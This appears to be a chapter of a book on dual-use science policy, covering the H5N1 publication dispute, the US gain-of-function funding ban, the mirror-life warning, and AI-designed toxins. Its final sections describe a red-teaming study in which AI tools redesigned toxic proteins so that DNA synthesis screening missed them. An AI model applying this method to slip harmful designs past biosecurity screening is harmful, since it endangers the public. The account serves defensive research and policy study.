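The next dispute began with two papers that university scientists submitted in October 2011. Both were about H5N1, a bird flu virus that has killed about half of the people known to have caught it but rarely passes from one person to another. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin-Madison sent its paper to *Nature*. Each team had investigated whether the virus could become able to spread through the air between mammals, and both found that it could.

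### From redaction to full publication

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's main funder of medical research, had paid for both studies. Its advisers on dual-use research, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, read the manuscripts that fall. According to the board's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), it thought the world should hear the main result. Nobody had known until then whether H5N1 could adapt to mammals, and if it could, it might one day cause a pandemic naturally. But the board also feared that the details would enable others to make such a virus. In December it recommended that the journals publish the papers without the details that someone could directly misuse.

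Selected scientists would still have received the full versions, as National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance* explained. The board had no power to enforce its advice, but NIH agreed with it, and both journals held the papers back, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. (CIDRAP is an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota that runs a news service.)

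In January 2012 leading flu researchers announced that they would stop such experiments for 60 days so that governments and the public could discuss them. Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the experiments did not resume until January 2013.

At a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, participants discussed unpublished data and the two teams clarified their findings. The participants favored publishing both papers in full, though not immediately. Fouchier and Kawaoka revised their manuscripts, and the American board met again in private on March 29 and 30. This time it unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It also recommended, by 12 votes to 6, publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper once he had clarified some scientific points.

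NIH endorsed both recommendations on April 20. By then the Dutch government was using export-control law to stop Fouchier from submitting his revised paper to an American journal, as CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* (2012) reported. The government soon gave him permission. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

### Why redaction failed

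A majority of the board now thought that the papers would not help anyone misuse the research in the near term, because the viruses they described did not appear to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. The majority also said that Fouchier should add nothing that would help someone make a virus with both properties. The six dissenters concluded that his manuscript already described one. So 18 advisers who had questioned the scientists in person could not agree on what the paper would enable a reader to do. Outsiders were in a worse position to judge, since the board had also relied on unpublished data about the spread of the virus and on a classified security briefing.

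Redaction had also proved very hard to carry out. If the journals left out the details, someone would have to decide who needed them, check those people, deliver the details and make sure that nobody passed them on. No organization had a system for this. Both the majority and the dissenters saw a "critical need" for one in March, and the board noted that many of the obstacles were legal. The Dutch government, for example, was treating a scientific manuscript as a controlled export. Tiered access, which gives the more sensitive parts of a result only to people who pass stricter checks, is a later attempt to build such a system.

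Foreign scientists and officials had some of the strongest claims to see the details. H5N1 circulated in poultry in countries such as Egypt and Indonesia, and the rest of the world depended on those countries for virus samples and news of outbreaks. The board worried that these countries would see the United States as withholding information that could protect their people, and so would cooperate less.

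Livermore could keep its physicists' bomb design secret without doing much harm, because hardly anyone needed it for protection. But supporters of the H5N1 research expected laboratories worldwide to use its details. The more useful the details were, the more people would have had to receive them, and the harder leaks would have been to prevent.

The redaction also may not have hidden much from a skilled attacker. It addressed the data hazard but left the idea hazard, since everyone would still have learned that H5N1 could adapt to mammals. The board itself noted that both teams had used well-known techniques. The two teams had also submitted similar results in the same month, which suggests that a third team could have reached them. But both teams worked in the same field with money from the same funder, so this is weak evidence of how soon a terrorist group would have succeeded. The missing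 details would have been a bigger obstacle for less skilled people.

The board concluded that reviewers should look for dual-use problems early in a project rather than when a manuscript is ready for publication. By then the scientists have the result, their colleagues have heard about it, and the virus is stored in a freezer.

### Benefits and objections

Defenders of the experiments claimed three main benefits: proof that the threat was real, better surveillance, and better preparation of vaccines.

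The proof that H5N1 could adapt to mammals was valuable to governments deciding how much to spend on pandemic flu, but they could have learned this from the redacted papers. The proof also didn't show that H5N1 would adapt this way outside the laboratory. As the dissenters on the board pointed out, viruses in nature may not take the same evolutionary path.

The majority hoped that scientists monitoring the virus in birds and people could look for the changes the two teams had found, and that officials could use the findings when choosing strains for vaccines. It admitted that more research was needed to validate these ideas. The dissenters thought that concentrating on the changes found in the laboratory might distract people from more important ones in nature. They also doubted that surveillance in 2012 could detect a highly transmissible flu virus before it had spread.

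Critics worried about accidents at least as much as misuse. In 2025, the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health noted that its former employee, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, had long called for stricter oversight because such research could lead to a pandemic. Redacting a paper doesn't reduce the risk of an accident, because the virus can escape whether or not anyone has read about it. The board found that both teams had worked under rigorous safety conditions, but it wanted qualified experts to review whether the rules were strict enough for viruses with greatly altered properties.

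The critics' other main objection was that scientists might learn the same things from safer research, using parts of a virus, weakened strains, natural strains or computer models. The American government later paid for a large study that compared these alternatives with gain-of-function research and tried to estimate the risks of both.

### What the Gryphon study measured

On October 17, 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the government paused new funding for some gain-of-function research. The pause covered projects that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza or two coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them. The government also asked researchers to voluntarily suspend any such projects already under way, regardless of who funded them. NIH then gave Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm in Maryland, a $1.1 million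 contract to assess the risks and benefits. The firm's draft report was 1,001 pages long, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*.

In *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, Casagrande (2016), Gryphon's lead investigator, summarized the findings for the board. The firm estimated the risk from accidents by multiplying the probability that an infection occurs outside the laboratory's containment, the probability that the outbreak then escapes local control, and the harm a global outbreak would do. This method suits accidents better than it suited terrorist plots in the government's secret bioterrorism model, because terrorists, unlike accidents, adapt to defenses.

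Gryphon found that even with the most contagious flu viruses, only a small minority of accidents would start a local outbreak, and only a minority of those outbreaks would become pandemics. But a modified flu strain that spread as easily as past pandemic strains and killed at least 5% of the people who fell ill would pose a greater pandemic risk than any natural strain yet identified. Every other combination of properties that the firm considered would be less risky overall than the natural strain behind the 1918 pandemic.

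The firm had too little data to say how likely any of this was. It could only compare a modified virus with a natural one, and NSABB (2016) explained in a draft report why such comparisons can mislead. A tenfold increase in a one-in-a-billion risk is still only one in 100 million, whereas doubling a one-in-a-hundred risk would be serious. The choice of natural virus also matters. For pandemic flu, Gryphon had chosen the 1918 strain, which is so dangerous that hardly any modification makes it look much worse. Some modifications might have looked alarming if Gryphon had used a milder strain. The board also thought that differences of about twofold were probably within the study's margin of error.

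Deliberate releases were even harder to estimate, so Gryphon instead calculated how often one would have to happen to match the risk from accidents. Someone would have to secretly infect a member of the public once every 50 to 200 years. Such an infection is much more likely to start an outbreak than an accident involving a laboratory worker, because laboratories monitor their workers' health and can isolate them. Casagrande concluded that security deserved as much attention as safety. The board accepted that the main threat came from insiders, or from outsiders working with them, but said that nobody could tell how likely these events were.

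### How Gryphon treated information risk

Gryphon separately assessed the risk that someone would misuse published research. It first asked whether a result could help an attacker. If so, it asked whether anyone had already published a method for achieving that result, and how simple the method was. If a method was already public, the firm considered the information risk to have already materialized and counted none as remaining. It concluded that further flu research carried minimal information risk because most of the methods were already published. It found that coronavirus research still carried a significant information risk, although a lack of suitable laboratory models held that research back.

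The board's draft expressed less concern. It described the information risk from future work on all three viruses as apparently small, because most of the relevant information was already public and an attacker could easily find information about more attractive pathogens. It added that scientific advances could change this judgment.

Gryphon's rule is a simple version of the question Shevlane and Dafoe later asked, which was whether the attacker would have had the knowledge anyway. It's a sensible start, since repeating what everyone can read does little harm. But most people may be unable to use a published method. Gryphon acknowledged that some published methods required real skill. A later paper might make them easier, confirm that they work, or explain a step that earlier scientists had left vague. Judge Warren had made a similar point about the public facts in the hydrogen bomb article.

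The rule also makes each publication easier to justify than the last. By 2016 Fouchier's and Kawaoka's papers were in the scientific literature, so publishing them presumably helped later flu research look safer. If a board approves a series of papers because each adds little to what is already public, it can end up releasing far more information than it would have approved at once.

Gryphon's report also created an information hazard. It ranked the changes that would make viruses more dangerous and noted which of them had no published method. But publishing it let both sides of the dispute examine the analysis. Fouchier and Kawaoka were on the program of the meeting that discussed it.

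The findings on benefits partly supported each side. The clearest benefit came from making seasonal flu viruses grow better for vaccine production, and the board did not consider experiments that improve the growth of weakened vaccine strains especially risky. Some coronavirus research also had benefits unavailable from other methods, particularly for developing animal models of disease. The evidence was weaker for work like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. Gryphon thought that this work helped officials judge the threat from animal flu viruses, especially when a virus had just appeared, but that other kinds of data contributed more. The board called this benefit controversial and said that surveillance would need other advances before it could make full use of such findings.

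The study did not put risks and benefits in comparable terms or estimate how likely the benefits were, so nobody could use it to calculate a net benefit. Its accident analysis also relied on interviews with the researchers who did the work, because only they knew the necessary details. The study did establish that "gain-of-function research" covers experiments with very different risks and benefits, so a rule that treats them all alike will ban useful work or permit dangerous work.

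### From a pause to a ban

In December 2017 the government ended the pause and began reviewing the riskiest proposals before funding them. A 2024 policy merged those reviews with the separate rules on dual-use research, as NIH explained to the scientists it funds. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that more studies would need special reviews, though the rules were narrower than an earlier proposal. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in *The New York Times* that Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus but was disappointed that the government would not give the public details of the risky research it evaluated.

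On May 5, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, directing agencies to suspend "dangerous gain-of-function research" and the White House to replace the 2024 policy. In June, the NIH notice *Terminating or Suspending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research* (2025) announced that the agency would end its support for such projects in certain foreign countries and suspend the rest.

More than a year later, on July 20, the United States Government (2026) issued the replacement policy, which bans federal funding for any project that meets two conditions. The project must aim for, achieve or pose a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent more harmful, helping it spread or bringing back an extinct one. It must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The ban covers projects on any biological agent, not just those on a list,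 including mirror organisms (microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules).

Scientists have to declare in writing whether a proposal might meet the definition. If it might, they and a committee at their institution assess its risks and benefits and write a plan for avoiding the banned outcomes. A single independent body then reviews the proposal and advises the funder, normally within 90 days. Its members must include experts in biology, medicine, security and law enforcement. The government has to publish their names, and the body has to report on its recommendations every year, with sensitive information removed. This partly answers Lipsitch's complaint about the 2024 policy. The body may also check up to a quarter of the declarations in which scientists reported nothing of concern. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding for life sciences for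 up to five years.

The policy would very likely have stopped the 2011 experiments, because NIH paid for both. It might not have stopped them if a private donor had paid, because the ban covers only federal funding. Institutions that receive federal money for life sciences must still report dangerous research that they do with other money. The government strongly encourages laboratories without federal money to adopt similar checks but does not require it. The government says it would need a new law to stop all such work in the United States, and in other countries it can only encourage people to stop.

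The policy's guidance to journals is light. Editors "could consider" reviewing manuscripts on potentially dangerous research more strictly, and journals should consider setting up procedures for this. Authors have to describe their precautions if a journal asks for them in cover letters. The board called for a way to share withheld results with people who need them, but 14 years later the policy doesn't create one. It relies mainly on preventing dangerous results from being produced. If one turns up unexpectedly, the scientists must stop work and report it within 24 hours. An editor who then receives the paper would have little more guidance than *Science* and *Nature* had in 2011.

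### Designing and making

The policy restricts making a dangerous agent much more than designing one. The ban does not cover purely computational research, even when scientists use it to design new biological agents, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern. The rules do apply if a proposal includes plans to make an agent designed this way.

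American law is much stricter about nuclear weapon designs, which are "born classified". There are reasons to treat biology differently. A design on a computer can't infect anyone by accident, and nobody can be sure it works until someone makes the agent. Scientists also use computational methods throughout biology, mostly for harmless purposes, so a broad ban would stop a lot of useful work.

But a design can spread more easily than a virus, and someone other than its designer can make the agent. Gryphon noted in 2016 that computational alternatives to gain-of-function experiments carry no safety risk and pose "an information risk only". The 2026 policy's definitions list an information hazard among the possible negative consequences of research, and scientists are to consider informational risks when they assess their proposals. Because of the exemption, these provisions have the least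 effect on the research most likely to produce only information. The White House science office is to convene a group of agencies to monitor where AI and biology meet, but the policy doesn't specify what the group should do if it finds something dangerous.

### Reactions and progress so far

Supporters regard the ban as overdue. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH director Jay Bhattacharya presented the ban as the first explicit prohibition of research that could endanger American lives. He also argued in *The Wall Street Journal* that funding agencies would no longer review their own work, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a *Science* news story. He is right about the review, but the independent body that conducts it only makes recommendations, and the agencies still decide what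 to fund.

An expert quoted by Infection Control Today (2026) asked what specific gap another oversight committee would fill. In 2011 there was an obvious gap, because NIH's advisers saw the H5N1 papers only after the work was finished. Since 2017 the government has reviewed some risky proposals before funding them, so a new committee would now mainly add independent reviewers and cover a much wider range of research.

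That wider range worries many scientists. ASM (2026), the American microbiologists' professional society, supports strong oversight but says that closing down research in the broadly defined categories would make it harder for the country to respond to outbreaks. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported that Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, would rather invest in safe facilities and training. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks the policy is meant to "put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious diseases. Gronvall also points out that scientists do experiments because they can't always predict the results, so it is hard to declare in advance that no banned outcome will occur.

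Even Lipsitch, who has wanted stricter rules for years, thinks officials could apply the policy in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. For example, Gryphon found that scientists need to study how viruses escape new drugs before regulators can approve those drugs, but making an agent resistant to treatment is one of the seven outcomes on the government's list. The policy states that it doesn't prohibit the development of essential medical products, and a footnote says that reviewers should weigh such benefits against the harm. Scientists planning one of these studies can't tell from this whether it is allowed, and they risk losing federal funding for five years if they guess wrong.

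The suspensions that began in 2025 suggest that officials may lean toward restriction. According to Huxiu's translation, 40 NIH projects remained on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics. Some of the others studied the antibodies that people produce against deadly viruses and didn't use pathogens directly. Scientists don't usually regard tuberculosis as a likely cause of a dangerous pandemic, though some of these projects may have had risks that outsiders don't know about.

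Agencies had put little of the new system into practice by the end of the summer. They had 90 days from the policy's release to set up the independent body, 120 to issue guidance to research institutions, and 180, or until mid-January 2027, to write the rules into their grants and contracts. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice dated July 28, said that flagged projects would stay paused until both the guidance and the review body were in place. NIH's web page *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* still described them as paused in early September. It is unclear whether agencies met the October deadline for the body or the November deadline for the guidance. The executive order had given the White House 120 days to replace the 2024 policy, but the replacement took more than 14 months.

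## Mirror life, a danger assessed on paper and published

The altered H5N1 viruses already existed when the papers about them reached the journals. In 2024, by contrast, a group of scientists warned about an organism that nobody could make yet and that probably nobody would be able to make for at least ten years.

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like left and right hands. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed molecules and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms throughout. Immune systems and natural predators recognize bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might spread through people, animals, plants and soil with little to stop it.

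### From a funding idea to a warning

In February 2019, some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists spent four days in Virginia thinking of bold ideas for the National Science Foundation to fund, and mirror bacteria were a strong contender, as Ornes reported in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (2026). The idea appealed partly because it seemed safe. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* (2026), the geneticist George Church and Ed Regis had proposed in their book *Regenesis* that mirror life could serve as a sandbox for experiments because it would not interact with other living things.

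Also in 2019, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy began paying Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, to study biosecurity. His work included mirror life, which someone in Open Philanthropy's own biosecurity group had suggested looking into. The assessment that eventually followed reversed the sandbox argument: an organism that nothing in nature can infect or digest has no natural check on its numbers.

In December 2024 *Science* published *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), whose 38 authors included Esvelt and Church. A 299-page technical report with 24 authors came out alongside it, according to Myers in *Scientists Call for Halt to Creation of Mirror Bacteria*. The group included two Nobel laureates, 16 members of national academies and former recipients of a 2019 grant to build mirror cells, according to McCarty and Moorhouse in *The Dangers of Mirrored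 Life*. The grant recipients were arguing against their own project, which makes the warning more credible.

"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" concluded that mirror bacteria would probably evade many immune defenses and could infect an unusually wide range of species. The paper could not rule out lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Scientists might try to make a mirror bacterium safe by having it depend on something found only in the laboratory, but once it existed, someone else could remove that safeguard fairly easily. Drugs and resistant crops might protect some places, but nobody could deploy them throughout the world's ecosystems. The benefits looked small, since chemists can make useful mirror molecules without a mirror organism. The paper therefore recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria and that funders refuse to pay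 for attempts.

Most of them had been skeptical at first. They called their analysis "necessarily uncertain" and gave no probability for a catastrophe. One author, the biochemist Michael Kay, said in a statement quoted by IFLScience that they did not have enough information to estimate the risk definitively.

Some steps in the argument are much firmer than others. Jack Szostak, one of the Nobel laureates, was completely sure that mirror bacteria would resist the viruses that normally kill bacteria, according to Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025). He predicted that they would also escape the immune system, completely or almost completely. This prediction has some experimental support, because mirror proteins resist being cut up, which normally has to happen before an immune response, and don't reliably trigger antibodies. The weakest step is from a single infection to a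 global invasion, which depends on how a living mirror population would fare in soil, water and animals.

The authors judged the capability to be at least a decade away, and two of them later gave a range of 10 to 30 years. The cost would be about half a billion dollars, according to The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026), published by the research organization RAND in November 2026, gave the same range of 10 to 30 years.

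### The decision to publish

The technical report explains in one section why its authors released it. They acknowledged that it would draw attention to something destructive and that publicity isn't always the best way to deal with a threat, but they thought publicity was necessary here for two reasons.

One reason for publishing was that, without a warning, well-meaning scientists would probably make mirror bacteria eventually. Many researchers hoped to, several funders had supported them, and an accident could do irreversible harm. Scientists might also make some of the most dangerous modifications for innocent reasons, such as making the bacteria easier to grow.

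The other reason concerned deliberate misuse. Building a mirror bacterium within a decade would take an effort comparable to the Human Genome Project, which no terrorist group could manage alone. But scientists doing ordinary research would gradually complete much of the work. If scientists agreed not to make certain critical components, and someone monitored sales of key materials, the task might stay out of reach for much longer. The authors wanted discussion of such measures to begin while the obstacles were still formidable.

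They kept the manuscript private before publication (one copy is headed "Confidential: Not for Further Circulation"). But neither of their reasons for publishing depends on having left anything out, and the article describes in general terms how someone might eventually proceed. They argued that disclosure gave a would-be attacker very little to act on in the near term.

This position is much easier than the one Bostrom imagined for Szilard, who could not explain the danger of a household nuclear weapon without telling people how to build one. A reader of the *Science* article would still need decades of expensive work to make a mirror bacterium. Shevlane and Dafoe use the term "Goldilocks zone" for people who could use a result but could not have found it themselves, and in 2024 that zone was close to empty. The people nearest to making a mirror bacterium were academic scientists, who could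 respond to the warning by stopping. They also needed a full argument, because they began as skeptics, like most of the authors, and a bare statement that mirror life was dangerous would hardly have persuaded them.

The idea hazard may do harm later, since the article will still be in every university library if the work becomes cheap in the 2040s. In March 2026, the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that continued progress could reduce the cost and widen the range of people who might try, according to the journalist Tom Ireland's *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026). Church is less reassuring about the near term than most of the other authors. According to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, Church said that somebody "sufficiently mischievous" could already start from published work.

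The idea was older than the 2024 article, however. James Smith, one of its authors, listed earlier warnings in *Opening remarks* (Smith, 2025), a set of workshop slides. A 1992 letter in *Science* said that mirror life would have built-in immunity to attack from normal life, and that anyone planning to synthesize life should think about this before getting started. *WIRED* made a similar point in 2010. The 2024 article mainly added detail, prestige and attention. Attention can be dangerous by itself, as al-Qaeda's interest in bioterrorism showed. But the earlier warnings got little attention, and Ireland notes that the European Union, the United States and China all funded mirror life projects, some as recently as 2019.

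The authors might instead have warned the few relevant laboratories and funders in private. This could well have stopped the existing projects, since some of the people behind them were already in the group. But a private warning would not have reached a student or a company that took up the idea ten years later. John Glass, another author, could imagine a drug company promising to build mirror life and keep it safely contained. Secrecy would also have made it hard for legislators to ban mirror life, because nobody would have been allowed to describe it to them.

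Published rules about where scientists should stop can also help an attacker set priorities, because the rules have to identify the components that matter most. Adamala and colleagues recommended that nobody make a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. That recommendation reveals very little, because any biologist knows that an organism needs both. A more precise rule would be easier to enforce but would reveal more to an attacker.

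### Is the alarm premature?

Scientists still disagree widely about the danger. When Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, asked experts for their views, one said "not at all", because nobody had come close to making it, and another was terrified that if something like this got out, "we're done". The first answer is about timing, and the scientists who published the warning would largely agree with it. Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell, raised a more substantial doubt, which is that nobody knows whether a mirror organism would be viable, competitive or stable outside very controlled conditions.

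The biochemist Andrew Ellington expected mirror organisms to be at a severe competitive disadvantage and questioned the need to raise an alarm so early, according to Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. Much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness for them, and ordinary bacteria would compete for the rest. Adamala and colleagues acknowledge this disadvantage but argue that many environments contain enough usable food, and that freedom from predators could outweigh it. Theory alone doesn't show which effect is larger. Other scientists responded in *Science* that the assessment should also consider the sugar chains on cell surfaces, because the immune system might recognize their mirror versions.

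*Microbial Primer* (Cooper and Sweere, 2026) replies on infection that an animal's body without an effective immune response is a mild environment full of nutrients, so even a bacterium without toxins or other usual means of causing disease would be extremely dangerous. The primer also argues that neither secure laboratories nor countermeasures could reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Vaughn Cooper was one of the 38 authors, so the primer restates their case and does not independently support it.

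Two microbiologists outside the group offer more independent support. In *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2026) applied a framework they had developed for gain-of-function experiments and concluded that mirror molecules are worth pursuing but that the potential risks of mirror organisms "currently far outweigh the benefits".

A ban can therefore make sense even to someone who thinks a catastrophe unlikely, as long as the organism would be of little use. Judge Warren's "disparity of risk" is too broad as a general rule, but it is a better argument when a ban would give up little of value. Some scientists, however, think mirror organisms would be worth a lot. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* (2026) says the discussion has concentrated too much on the dangers. At a Biophysical Society of Japan symposium described in *Mirror life at the crossroads*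 (2026), a speaker presented estimates of the economic value of mirror drugs and materials, and said that synthesizing mirror life would greatly speed up their development. Adamala and colleagues think chemists can make the molecules by other means. The two sides therefore disagree partly about manufacturing costs, which people can investigate safely.

Critics have a stronger case against early restrictions on related research. Mirror molecules last longer in the body than ordinary ones, which makes them promising as drugs. Scientists who try to build ordinary cells from scratch learn a lot about how life works. Progress in both fields could eventually help someone make a mirror cell. Adamala and colleagues did not want new restrictions on most of this research, but two of them admitted in Think Global Health in 2025 that it was unclear what the rules on mirror genomes and proteins should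 be or how to enforce them.

### Conferences and commitments since 2024

The warning led to several meetings in 2025. In February, after a meeting at Asilomar in California, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. A conference at the Institut Pasteur in Paris followed in June, and a technical workshop in Manchester in September. Germany's biosafety commission endorsed the warning's recommendations that month, according to *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* (2026), and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium.

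The American national academies held a two-day workshop at the end of September. The proceedings, National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), record individual opinions and no consensus. One participant said that significant evidence for assessing the threat was lacking, and another that it was too early to identify ways to reduce the risk. Others wanted research to pause at clear technical milestones while people reviewed the evidence. Ellington, despite doubting the early alarm, suggested that making one particular component might be a red line.

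Several private funders, including the Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, have promised not to support the creation of mirror organisms. In February 2026 a Chinese and an American policy organization jointly called for national and international frameworks to address the risk. The American funding ban of July 2026 covers the creation of mirror organisms.

The agreement is less independent than the number of meetings suggests. Open Philanthropy helped pay for the technical report and then for the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that organizes discussion of the subject and whose advisory committee includes eleven of the *Science* authors. The fund asked the national academies to hold their workshop and worked with other institutions on the conferences. These ties don't make the conclusions wrong, and the academies gave skeptics plenty of opportunity to make their case.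 But many of the later statements rely on the original analysis instead of assessing the danger afresh.

The warning seems to have stopped work on mirror life. Two authors wrote in *Think Global Health* that they knew of no scientist who still had the long-term goal of creating it, and that all known research toward it had halted. Ireland found no known projects in July 2026 either. Some researchers who had wanted to build mirror cells publicly gave up the goal, so the warning probably deserves much of the credit. But the goal was decades away, which made it easier to give up than a nearly finished experiment. These reports also cover only known work, so they would miss a secret project.

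Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, argue that governments can't wait for a clearer sign of danger, because defense might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. They call secrecy "infeasible and destabilizing", since the materials and skills exist worldwide. They want the United States to work openly with other scientific powers, especially China, and to commit to never making mirror life, even if it suspects that someone else is trying. American agencies took the opposite approach in the 1990s, when they ran germ-weapon tests in secret. Openness would avoid the suspicion that such secrecy can cause.

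Kalra and colleagues also give reasons someone might go ahead anyway. A government might reject the scientists' concerns, believe it could manage the risks, or assume that mirror life would make a controllable weapon. Publication could encourage that last mistake if a reader accepted the claim that mirror bacteria have no natural enemies but not the claim that they would also kill the people who released them.

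### A conclusion that is hard to test

The mirror life assessment is especially abstract. It draws on what biologists already knew about handedness, immunity and ecology, and makes a recommendation without anyone having designed or made a particular organism. The Nth Country Experiment, by contrast, depended on an actual bomb design. Because the argument about mirror life applies to more or less any robust mirror bacterium, the published assessment could give its full reasoning without including a design.

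The drawback is that nobody can safely check the whole conclusion, because the only complete test would be to create the mirror life that the authors want to prevent. According to notes from a meeting of experts that the British government held in January 2025, "We won't understand many risks associated with mirror life unless it comes into being".

Scientists can still test parts of the argument by studying how immune systems respond to individual mirror molecules, which can't reproduce. Participants in the national academies' workshop suggested testing agreed components in animals or lab-grown miniature organs. Adamala and colleagues support such work if it is open and international and produces neither mirror bacteria nor their key precursors. A strong immune response would be a reason to worry less about infection. But these experiments can't test Ellington's objection, which is about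 how a living population would compete in soil or seawater.

The authors would reconsider a ban if compelling evidence showed that mirror life was not extraordinarily dangerous, but such evidence may be impossible to get without a mirror organism. If they are wrong about the danger, the ban could therefore last indefinitely, and the world would lose whatever benefits mirror organisms might have provided. That loss is worth accepting if the benefits are as small as they think. Few other threats can be judged to this extent from a general principle, and the altered anthrax strain certainly cannot.

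## Toxins redesigned by computer, with the data restricted

Scientists could warn about mirror life without designing a particular organism. Software now lets people design thousands of specific harmful molecules without making any of them, and any design that would work is a data hazard.

### A warning from a drug company

In 2021 a Swiss government laboratory for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons held a conference on the security risks of new technology. Hendrix reported in *Researchers Warn AI for Drug Discovery Could Make Biochemical Weapons* (2022) that the guests included researchers from a North Carolina company that used AI to look for new medicines. The researchers wondered whether they could use such software to look for poisons instead, and later tried it.

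Fabio Urbina and colleagues published the result in March 2022. In less than six hours, the system proposed 40,000 molecules that met their criteria, according to Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025). Some were known chemical weapons, and others were new molecules that the software predicted would be more toxic. The researchers made none of them, withheld the new structures, and published the rest as a warning. *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), from King's College London, where one of the researchers worked, called the paper a "wake-up call" for people who use AI to discover drugs.

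In *A different shade of grey*, Von Csefalvay (2022) called the threat an "unreasonable spectre" and remarked that the world already had enough chemical weapons. The figure of 40,000 shows how fast software can suggest molecules, but not how many would be as toxic as predicted or whether anyone could make them.

The announcement may also have been an attention hazard. It publicized widely, with a memorable number, that software for finding medicines could be turned to this use, and keeping the structures secret did not prevent that. The warning was of some use to drug companies, but it offered no remedy, so they could do little except guard their software more carefully. The two criticisms partly cancel out, since publicizing a slight threat does less harm, although there is also less reason to do it.

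### How DNA companies check their orders

The next team to try something similar was testing a particular defense, and could hope to fix any weakness it found. A scientist who wants to study a protein can order the DNA that encodes it from a company, which ships it within days. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* describes two checks the company does before making the DNA. Software compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins, and flags close matches for review. The company also checks who the customer is, whether the institution is legitimate and whether the stated purpose is plausible.

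Gene synthesis companies have screened orders since about 2010. An industry group that became the International Gene Synthesis Consortium introduced the first measures in 2009, and the American health department issued recommendations in 2010, according to EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025). The consortium now has more than 40 members in 10 countries. But screening is still largely voluntary and its quality varies between companies, as Microsoft acknowledged in a statement summarized in Digital Watch's *Microsoft urges stronger biosecurity safeguards as AI transforms biotechnology*.

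The check is valuable because many protein designs must go through a fairly small number of companies before anyone can make them. Attempts to abuse the system seem to be very rare. James Diggans, who runs biosecurity at the DNA maker Twist Bioscience, told reporters the company had referred fewer than five orders to law enforcement in ten years. He thinks the number of people actually trying may be close to zero. The company's count is reassuring, but it includes only orders that somebody noticed.

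### 76,000 designs

In the fall of 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing a workshop on AI and biosecurity and wanted a concrete case for the participants. He asked Bruce Wittmann, a Microsoft scientist, whether freely available AI tools could redesign a toxic protein so that it might still work but the screening software would miss it. They called this kind of redesign paraphrasing, and the work became the Paraphrase Project.

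They began with one well-known toxin. Thousands of redesigned versions passed almost undetected through the screening systems of Twist and another large supplier, Integrated DNA Technologies. Jake Beal, whose team at RTX BBN Technologies makes screening software, tried 10,000 versions on his own product. He told The Tech in *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025) that they passed "like a hot knife through butter".

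A flaw that affected only one toxin would have been easy to fix, so the team widened the test to 72 proteins. Sixty-two were toxins, mostly under export controls or similar restrictions, and ten came from viruses. The software produced about 76,000 redesigned versions, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. The work was red-teaming, in which people act as attackers to find what a defense fails to stop. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues published it in *Science* in October 2025 as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*.

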